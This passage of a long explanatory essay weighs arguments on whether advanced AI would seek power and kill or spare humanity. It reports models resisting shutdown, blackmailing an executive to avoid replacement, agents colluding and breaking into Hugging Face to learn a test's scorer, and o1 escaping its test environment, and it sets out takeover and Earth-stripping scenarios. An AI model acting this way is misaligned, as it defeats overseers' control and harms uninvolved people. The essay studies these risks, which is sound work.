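This is a fair criticism of counting values. But whether an AI could easily have ended up with much worse values is partly an empirical question, and Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code is less reassuring than his example. People's values may be harder to overturn than GPT-4o's were.

### Desires drawn at random

Even if an AI's desires are effectively random, it's not clear that it would seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and works out what rationality alone would lead her to do.

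Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable for Sia, a superintelligence, to have and what it would be rational for her to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or gather resources would delay the milk. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia could get these things at little cost is already making an assumption about her desires.

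Gallow then assumes that we expect every possible way the world could go to satisfy Sia equally well, that she is as likely to like each one more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that we can learn nothing about what she thinks of some from what she thinks of others. From these assumptions, he proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is going to sleep.

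This doesn't contradict the result about shutdown, because Gallow makes different assumptions. The agent in Turner and colleagues' model cares only about the states it visits, while Gallow lets Sia care about everything, including which act she performs. If she loves calculating pi, she might dislike pausing to convert humanity into computers, even if the computers would be useful later.

When Sia has more than two options, some biases do appear. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results is a kind of average, and the very good and very bad ones partly cancel out. An act with a certain result has nothing to cancel it, so it's more likely to be the best option available (and also more likely to be the worst). If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much she might value an act A is proportional to

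‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of the world W if she does A. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for one with two equally likely outcomes. The effect can be small. In an example with three acts, Gallow finds that Sia would choose the least chancy about 38% of the time and the chanciest about 29%.

The other two biases are towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that give her more choices later. The second would presumably still favour staying on in the three-room example. But Gallow argues that having more choices is not the same as surviving or gaining power, although they may coincide in particular cases. For example, keeping Sia alive may leave more to chance if she is very disruptive. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources, and concludes that instrumental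 rationality supports Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

Christian Tarsney gives the most developed reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He models agents that choose between branching futures and care only about the final outcome, and he treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it, because the extra possibilities can't make the option worse and for some goals make it better. If that option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

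Survival, for example, offers an agent roughly everything that death offers and more, because a living agent can usually still do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. On Tarsney's assumptions, an agent may also be willing to take some risk to reach a more powerful position.

But in practice one option rarely includes everything another offers, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would be more likely to choose. In a case with four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome and make the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome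 prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. If the agent instead cares about achieving only one outcome, it prefers the second, which gives it a chance of a half rather than a third. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

Tarsney thinks convergence is much more predictive when absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. But if future AI systems live in a complicated world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

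Tarsney acknowledges that this is only a partial defence of the fear. He doesn't argue that AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train out dangerous tendencies. An AI could also be averse to seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we knew nothing about its preferences, we would have to consider an attraction to power just as likely. But we would know something, because developers can train for the aversion, and it matters whether they succeed. He notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

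In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin objects to an earlier step in the argument, saying that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one common view, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would otherwise have been. Sharadin concludes that neither this view nor its main rival supports the frightening versions of instrumental convergence.

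### Power over people

Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but someone can gain power to do things without disempowering anyone. Bales gives the example of a cancer researcher who discovers a cure. She may become rich and able to do much more, and her patients gain power too, because they live longer and can do more. Instrumental convergence is most directly about power to do things, so it would be a mistake to infer from it alone that powerful AI systems would disempower people.

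Tarsney gives an example in which even absolute power takes nothing from anyone. Some friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any other topping one of them suggested. Each friend can therefore get any pizza they like. People become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way.

An AI might still seek power over people as a means to something else. According to Bales, it could do so to use their work or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Both reasons depend on how capable the AI is. Suppose an AI runs a country's factories but needs engineers to repair the power lines. It can't rule the engineers if it's too weak, and it has little reason to if it becomes so capable that its robots do all the repairs and no human plan could threaten it. Bales calls the range in between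 the Goldilocks zone, where an AI is strong enough to rule people but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by them.

It isn't obvious that any AI will be in this zone. If capabilities grow gradually, some system will probably pass through it. Capabilities might also be uneven, so that a system was very good at seizing power but still needed human labor. But perhaps any machine able to control humanity would also be able to do without us. Or an AI might rule us for a while and then leave us alone once it no longer needed to control us, especially if its goals were modest. Even an AI within the zone would use force only if it expected that to work better than alternatives such as trade.

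An AI could also disempower people without ruling them. It might take land, money or factories that people need in order to gain power, or use its power to change the world in ways that made their lives harder. This could happen even if people had nothing to offer it and posed no threat, so it depends much more on whether the AI's goals are broadly scoped than on the Goldilocks zone.

Bales grants that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions are true. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

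### Would a modest goal be safer?

If broadly scoped goals are the problem, an obvious answer is to give AI systems narrower ones. Bales compares two stock-trading systems. One is meant to make as much money as it can, with no limit on when or how. The other is meant to give advice on a single trade within the next minute, so it has little to gain from controlling the world's economy.

Even a goal that looks limited can give an AI reason to keep using more resources. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, a sensible AI would still not be completely certain that it had counted correctly. It could count again, build better instruments, and count again with those. If its only aim is to make success as probable as possible, and it places no value on saving resources, it never has a reason to stop. It might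 turn a good part of the planet into equipment for checking the count.

The AI needed to make only a modest number of paperclips, but it still sought even minuscule increases in its chance of success. Bales therefore treats a goal as narrow only if the agent is also unconcerned with such increases. We could instead tell the AI to stop once it was 95% sure that it had made about a million paperclips. An agent like this, which accepts anything that is good enough, is called a satisficer. Making a million paperclips in an ordinary factory would be enough for it.

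A satisficer, an AI that seeks only a good enough result, could meet a production target by running an ordinary factory or by taking over the planet. It has no reason to prefer the factory, because both plans meet the target. Bostrom worries that it might choose an extreme plan because that was the first one it thought of, or that it might build another AI that was a maximiser. People tend to think of the factory first because they already have a sense of which plans are normal, which the satisficer may lack.

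Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) tries to put that sense of normality into the design. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, for example those that competent people might come up with. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and then picks at random from the top fraction q. This limits how much worse it can be than the ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million would be catastrophic, and q is 1%, then the quantilizer chooses a catastrophic plan at most once in ten thousand times:

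(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/10,000.

The guarantee is only as good as the collection of plans, and the risk adds up if the system makes millions of choices. A smaller q gives better results but weaker protection, so an ambitious company would be tempted to keep lowering it.

Even narrow goals might not always be safe. Bales considers a coalition of AI systems that could seize control of civilisation so easily that takeover would be the simplest way for each to achieve its small goal. They might sign a binding contract to take over together and then help one another. He points out that this requires very strong assumptions about the systems' power and ability to coordinate. He also accepts that many systems with narrow goals could harm people through their combined effects, even if none of them aimed to.

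Modest goals seem to reduce the danger considerably, provided that the AI limits its side effects and how certain it tries to be of success, as well as the number of paperclips it makes. It's harder to say whether developers can build such an AI, or whether they will want to if a more ambitious one earns more money.

### How AI systems have behaved

Researchers have tested language models for instrumental goals. One benchmark, InstrumentalEval, sets models tasks in six categories based on the tendencies that Omohundro and Bostrom described. As *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) explains, another language model judges each response, scoring it between 0 and 1 for instrumental convergence. A score above about a half counts as a positive, and the overall result is the share of positives. Because judges may disagree, researchers also measure how often two of them agree. Yufei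 He and colleagues reported the benchmark's first experiments in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), where one model that was told to make money tried to copy itself. But a written response to an imaginary situation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models simple tasks on a computer and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

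This is what Omohundro predicted, but a model might also interfere because it has misunderstood which instruction matters more. In *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models they tested stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Palisade's later results show that clear instructions do not always prevent resistance, but the strong effect of wording suggests that many models were trying to finish an assignment and had no settled wish to survive.

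Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models from several developers in fictional companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In many versions, the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs of the main test, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

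Some details don't fit instrumental convergence very well. Many models still turned to blackmail when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. An agent that cared only about the goal would have had little reason to object to such a successor. The models may have valued their own survival, or they may have been continuing the story the way stories about threatened machines usually go. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. That is worrying if those statements reflected what it believed. However, Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave few good options, and said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

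In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported on the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

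The incident supports Omohundro's prediction more strongly than the invented scenarios do. The agents seem to have had a narrow aim, but in pursuing it they gained access and cooperation that nobody had given them, to the detriment of a company that had no part in the test. The incident supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit much less, because wanting to know how a test is scored is very different from wanting to rule the people who set it. About 500 of the agents in the same evaluation also took no part in the attack.

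## How could an indifferent AI make Earth unlivable?

An AI that wanted resources would have to do something physical before its goal killed anyone. In two stories from the early literature, an AI turns the planet into equipment. Later writers have tried to explain why an AI would do this and how people would die, and readers can check some of their claims with simple arithmetic.

### Paperclips and a proof

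Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. He first used the example to show how little a machine's motives might resemble ours. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence turns all of Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He argued that designers must choose a superintelligence's first goals with great care, because it might soon be too powerful for anyone to correct. He still thought that building one carefully and as soon as possible would keep the overall risk lowest, since it could help with other dangers.

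According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the story, the product is paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip-maximizing machine and paperclips arouse no strong feelings. A goal like winning wars, by contrast, would seem dangerous in itself.

In the other story, people ask a computer to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits the story to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, who suggested that such a machine might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names Minsky only as a possible source, and in its version the machine uses up the whole solar system. Minsky (1984) made the underlying point when he looked forward to computers that we could simply tell what we want, but warned that it is always dangerous to give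 up responsibility for understanding exactly how they will achieve it.

Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which can always make one more paperclip, the AI in Minsky's story would be finished once it found a proof. The harm would come during the search, which could be very long if the problem were hard enough.

According to the online biography *Marvin Lee Minsky*, Minsky himself found such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he expected developers to test an AI thoroughly before using it. His reason is less reassuring since July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

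Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given three reasons why an AI that was truly indifferent to us would kill us rather than leave us living among its factories. Living things contain energy it could use. The Sun contains far more, and taking that energy would leave Earth dark and frozen. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that threatened the first.

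### Burning the biosphere

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. He warned that he hadn't checked the figure for years.

For land, he was about right. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, and burning them would release roughly 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon:

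5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 4 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J.

The energy stored in the world's land plants averages about 150 million joules per square metre of land. Each square metre receives about 16 million joules of sunlight a day on average, so its plants hold about as much energy as arrives in eight or nine days.

An AI could burn the world's forests for energy only once. In about 50 microseconds, the Sun gives off as much energy as the entire biosphere contains, an amount that would last humanity over thirty years at its present rate of use. The forests might therefore be worth burning for an AI that was confined to Earth and had an industry about the size of ours, but an AI that could tap the Sun on a large scale would gain almost nothing from them. It would gain even less from us, since the bodies of all eight billion people hold only two or three days' worth of humanity's energy use.

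Soares replies that a completely indifferent AI will harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. That is true, but it leaves out what else the machines felling a forest could have done. If they would gain more by building solar collectors, the AI has a reason to leave the trees until it runs out of better projects. The energy in living things is therefore a weak motive for killing anyone. The AI's use of energy from other sources could be much more dangerous.

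### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, less than 0.02% of the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. Our waste heat warms the planet as a whole far less than our greenhouse gases do.

A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction f of the absorbed sunlight, the warming is

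ΔT = T × [(1 + f)^¼ − 1].

We can take T as 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, or as 288 kelvin, the average surface temperature. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight then warms Earth by 0.6 to 0.7 degrees, and 10% warms it by 6 to 7 degrees. These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice, which would probably at least double the warming.

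To reach 1%, energy use would have to grow sixtyfold, which takes about six doublings. Reaching 10% takes a little over nine. At 2% growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so reaching 10% would take more than three centuries. But if automated factories built more factories and power stations fast enough to double energy use every year, it would take less than ten years, and one more year would bring the warming to 12 or 13 degrees. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that at about 7 degrees of warming, some regions would at times become too hot and humid for people to survive without cooling. At 11 or 12 degrees, those regions would include the places where most people now live.

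Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed Earth anyway. Most of the extra heat would have to come from nuclear or fossil fuel, or from power beamed down from space. If engineers could make fusion work on this scale, the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans could supply power at the 10% level for about forty million years.

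An AI would have its own reason to limit the warming, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But equipment designed for the heat could keep running long after harvests had failed, so the AI might tolerate much higher temperatures than we can.

A common objection is that the AI would leave Earth long before that. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and in space an AI could spread its radiators over as large an area as it needed. These are good reasons to expect the industry that uses the most power to leave Earth eventually. But the AI would start here, where the factories are, and it might do a lot of damage before it left. Moving to space would also bring it to the energy source in Soares's second reason.

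### Blocking the Sun

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might collect most of the Sun's energy. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg weren't writing about dangerous AI, but wanted to show that humans or aliens could send probes to other galaxies using fairly few resources, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens.

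The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the available energy goes into launching material off the planet. Factories turn this material into collectors, which send power back to Mercury to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight caught arrives as usable power, that half of Mercury is suitable material, and that it takes five years to turn material into collectors in the right orbits. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. If made of iron half a millimetre thick, the reflecting surfaces would have enough area to surround the Sun completely at Mercury's distance.

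A simpler model shows why people on Earth would notice so late. Suppose the collectors' total area doubles every year until they surround the Sun. Then n years before the end they block a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of Earth's sunlight. That is a tenth of one per cent ten years before, less than 1% seven years before, an eighth three years before and a half one year before. Astronomers might watch the swarm grow for decades, but farmers would have little to complain about until the last few years. (In Armstrong and Sandberg's version the worst dimming might come after Mercury had gone, because the last collectors would still need five years of processing.)

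Even a finished swarm might let some light through. If the collectors moved in random orbits, many would shade one another, and about 37% of the sunlight would escape. If the AI had any reason to, it could also leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy.

Soares expects Earth to freeze, but that is less certain. The solar collectors would give off waste heat, and some of it would reach Earth as infrared, which might keep the planet fairly warm. Crops would still fail, because they can't grow on infrared.

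The timetable is probably too optimistic. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the plan, Mercury's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin if all the Sun's power went to the planet and turned into heat. The most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. If each joule used to lift material came with another joule of heat that Mercury had to radiate away, removing the planet would take about 50 years at full power with launching equipment that could work at 4,000 kelvin. It would take more than 800 years at 2,000 kelvin, roughly where Mercury's rocks melt.

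The essay also considers ways round the problem, including lighter collectors and mining asteroids, which have weaker gravity and are spread out enough to shed heat more easily. By my own simple calculation, half the mass of the asteroid belt would cover the same sphere with iron foil about four thousandths of a millimetre thick. That is still thicker than the film Armstrong and Sandberg have in mind, although their film would also need struts. And the AI could cause famine well before finishing the swarm.

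So overheating is a strong objection to the 31-year estimate but a weaker one to the whole idea. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as collectors can power the production of more collectors. But they consider only what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth.

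### A rival machine

Soares's remaining reason is that humanity might be no match for a superintelligence, but could build another one that was. He thinks it would probably be easier for the first AI to take us apart than to protect everything it owned against whatever we might build next.

An AI could want to stop people from building a rival from its first day, long before it had any use for a Dyson swarm. But this is a better reason to take away people's means of building one than to kill them. Training a powerful AI takes advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories, and large data centres, which are hard to hide. An AI could seize those and leave a rice farmer in Laos alone. It would have reason to kill everyone only if it couldn't otherwise be sure of stopping them, or if watching them forever took more resources than it was worth. As with Bales's Goldilocks zone, the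 motive also weakens if the AI is far ahead of any newcomer, and attacking humanity would be riskiest when the AI is only slightly ahead.

Heating the planet or dimming the Sun would take years of enormous construction, and people could resist by refusing permission, cutting the power or bombing the launch sites. An AI would therefore probably need to gain control over people, or persuade enough of them to help, before the work became dangerous. But the ability to resist wouldn't necessarily make us safer. If people could wreck its factories, an indifferent AI would have a reason to act against them first.

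### Skylarks, horses and conquered peoples

Skylarks nest on the ground, and a farmer who ploughs up a meadow destroys their nests without wishing them any harm. Habitat loss is probably the closest parallel to an indifferent AI, because it can wipe out animals that nobody hates or has any use for. Unlike skylarks, people could resist, for example through the courts or by sabotage. But the comparison may still understate the danger. People set aside nature reserves because some of them care about wildlife, and a truly indifferent AI would have no such reason to protect human habitat.

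Soares uses horses to answer the objection that we haven't killed all the cows. The United States had over 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. He says the horses that remain after losing their economic use are there because some people like them. He thinks cows have survived partly because we can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful to us, and cultured meat may change that.

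What happened to horses suggests that being useful is poor protection once something better comes along. But horse numbers fell partly because breeders produced fewer foals, and people decide for themselves whether to have children. People also own everything an AI would need at present, while horses never owned the farms they worked on, so the comparison fits us best if we have already lost control.

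Colonised peoples could organise, bargain and fight, so their history suggests how human resistance to a superintelligence might go. The Spanish conquest of the Inca shows that a small group with better weapons and organisation can defeat a much larger one. Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred Spaniards when he captured the Inca emperor, and he went on to bring down a state of millions. In Australia, British settlers took the land and largely disregarded Aboriginal institutions.

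These conquerors had help, however. Disease and civil war had already weakened the Incas, and Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with support from peoples the Aztecs had subjugated. An AI might also find human allies, but it couldn't count on an epidemic unless it caused one. Many colonisers also wanted labour or converts, so they weren't simply indifferent to the people they conquered. Counting only the successful conquests also overstates how reliably the stronger side wins. The Norse, for example, gave up their settlement in North America, partly because of fighting with the people who lived there, according to the sagas.

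### Routes other than industry

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Its five categories are killings that no one intended and killings intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI systems. If someone means to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies, the paper counts the killing as intentional.

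In one scenario, AI makes Earth unlivable unintentionally. Machines come to do most of the world's work and buy most of its goods, until using land for solar panels is more profitable than growing crops on it. Pollution that doesn't affect machines builds up, and people with little money or political power can no longer get enough food.

An indifferent AI could cover farmland with solar panels before waste heat became a serious problem. Covering all the world's cropland with today's panels would supply perhaps 15 to 30 times the energy humanity now uses, depending on the spacing. Energy use would reach that level after four or five doublings, while the first 1% of extra heat takes six. Deserts have room for a great many panels, but an AI that gave no weight to food would have little reason to use them first if farmland was closer to its factories.

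In the scenario about states, governments let automated weapons respond instantly to any intrusion, and the fighting escalates faster than their leaders can stop it. In the scenario about institutions, robotics companies and governments go to war, and eventually one company releases a weapon it can't contain. In a third, a few people who want everyone dead use AI to plan and rehearse an attack. In the last, AI systems take power, keep the surviving humans entertained while those humans are still useful, and then harvest the biosphere for materials and fuel.

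Soares's indifferent AI could kill people as a side effect of blocking the Sun to get energy, or intentionally, to stop them from building a rival. Inspectors who searched an AI's plans for any intention to kill might catch the second case but miss the first, because a plan to build solar collectors need not mention people.

Critch and Tsimerman offer these as possibilities to avoid and don't estimate how likely they are. Several depend more on human hostility than on an AI's goals, so making AI care about people would not by itself rule them out. Wars and epidemics tend to leave survivors, who might rebuild, but losing sunlight or farmland across the whole planet would be much harder to survive.

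## Would it leave people a small share?

An AI that took nearly all of the Sun's energy could let Earth keep its sunlight at very little cost. Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches it is

πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would leave us alone, since with a whole solar system to use it would hardly miss what falls on one small planet.

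### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He would never miss the money, but he won't send it to you, because whether he spends it depends on what he wants and has little to do with how rich he is. Similarly, an AI that collected all the Sun's light would get slightly more of whatever it wanted than one that left a gap for Earth, so it would close the gap if it had no interest in anything on Earth.

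This is a sound reply to the argument from size alone, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it is more than that. The comparison is a weaker guide to whether an AI would feel any concern for us. Arnault has to refuse most people because giving $77 to each would bankrupt him before he had paid a third of humanity. An AI would get few requests that took as little of its resources as sparing the only inhabited planet it knew of.

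Yudkowsky agrees that the price would be no obstacle for an AI that cared. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Feeding those bodies takes far more, because crops store only a small fraction of the light that falls on them.)

He also has to explain why any AI would want all the light, when a few gigawatts might be enough for some. He answers that if OpenAI made an AI that went to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that keep working on hard problems, and training already produces some of this persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found an unintended way to control the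 software running the test, started a new copy of the program, and made it output the answer.

o1 persisted at its task but didn't pursue anything beyond the answer, which is different from having a drive to acquire resources. Yudkowsky's better argument is that one ambitious AI could take all the sunlight, however many modest ones there were, unless the others stopped it. He adds that an AI with a hundred jumbled desires would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always serve. But similar reasoning supports the optimists' view, because one of the hundred might be a slight wish for people to survive.

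### Slight concern for people

In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the optimists' case. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

In his view, most of this comes from delay and very little from sunlight. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth livable might slow it down by something like a month. A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep slipping out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year for each year of delay. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's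 delay costs about

3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion

of everything within reach. A month's delay costs one part in 66 billion, which is inside Christiano's range.

Christiano observes that humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, and even on respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. He expects advanced AI systems to have messy preferences too, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of those preferences would favour the civilisation that built the system. A language model is also more likely than a mind drawn at random to care slightly about people, because it is trained on human writing and trained to be considerate.

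However, "slight concern" can mean several things, and some of them would save nobody. An AI might divide its resources among its desires. If it gave people a billionth of them, that would be more than sixty times what it would lose by a month's delay. Or the AI might compare the possible uses of each piece of matter and choose the one it likes best. A gardener who loves roses, quite likes daisies and wants only to get as much enjoyment as possible from her flower bed would plant only roses. An AI that chose this way could prefer people to empty space and still leave them nothing.

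A third kind of AI would put a fixed value on the people who already exist. In a comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), a reader imagines one that counts each killing as −1 and each star it can use as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would leave us the Sun. The reader thinks it would also slow down its industry to spare us. But if it could reach four billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars, every hour of delay would lose it about eight million stars, so it wouldn't wait much more than an hour.

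Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, means the first kind of concern, in which the AI will give up a small share of whatever it turns out to have. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people who care a lot about consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That seems right about people, but the reason may be that most of us strongly object to killing, rather than that we have a slight concern for others that outweighs a galaxy. An AI with such a strong objection would probably spare us whichever of these amounts it had to give up, but we can't assume that one that cared only slightly about people would do the same.

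The AI would also have to like us as we are. Soares points out that people who preserve the environment might still make deep changes to it, for example to stop wild animals suffering. An AI with a slight fondness for something like humans might replace us with a version it preferred. And if a small preference is enough to decide whether an AI spares us, a small preference for something else could lead it not to. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

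### Why trade might not protect us

People might instead survive by being useful. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of A or 100 units of B, while a person can make 1 unit of A or half a unit of B. The AI gives up 10 A for each B it makes, but the person gives up only 2, so the person should make B and trade it for A. If they trade at 5 A per B, she gets 2.5 A for an hour's work instead of the 1 A she could have made herself. The AI gives her 2.5 A for half a unit of B, and it would have had to give up 5 A to make that itself. Both are better off, although the AI is a thousand times better than she is at making A and two hundred times better at making B.

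Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that AI won't make human workers redundant, on the grounds that people are short of time while AIs are short of computing power, and these limits differ enough to leave some work for people.

But the person needs land and energy to stay alive. Suppose the AI could use them to make 20 units of A an hour. Her work is worth at most 5 units an hour to the AI, even if it pays her nothing. The AI therefore gains more by taking them, and she starves. Comparative advantage shows that trading with her is better for the AI than ignoring her, but not that it is better than taking what she lives on.

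Progress could make her position worse. If the AI became ten times better at making both goods, it would still give up 10 A for each B, so her half unit would still be worth 5 A. But the same land might now yield 200 A. She would be worth keeping only if she became forty times more productive or the AI ran short of something only she could provide.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with the fate of horses after the car, and with the European conquest of the Americas. Native Americans had plenty to trade, but their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. *On comparative advantage and AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person at any task) applies the point to wages. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee everyone a job, or a wage high enough to live on. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that the economics writer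 Noah Smith, who is optimistic about human employment, accepts that the principle could break down if people and AIs competed for something scarce, such as energy.

*Comparative advantage and AI* discusses the view that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, not because one is more powerful. On this view, we don't trade with mosquitoes because they can't keep an agreement, and people are in a better position because they can. The paper's reply is that we might wipe out mosquitoes even if we could trade with them, and that a superintelligence might find us too hard to coordinate with. Even if it could coordinate with us, that wouldn't make trading with us worth more to it than our land.

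The law stops an employer from seizing a worker's house, even if the employer would profit from it. Whether a superintelligence would leave people a small share therefore depends largely on whether anything would stop it from taking what it wanted.

### A selfish AI with reasons to hold back

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that self-interest could stop a superintelligence from taking everything. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If a government is able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish and asks what else might restrain it.

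Competition might lead a superintelligence to leave people a small share if there are several AIs, each controlling its own territory. People whose AI robs them can move to another AI's territory, and the first AI then loses the zinc they produce. Each AI therefore has a reason to take less.

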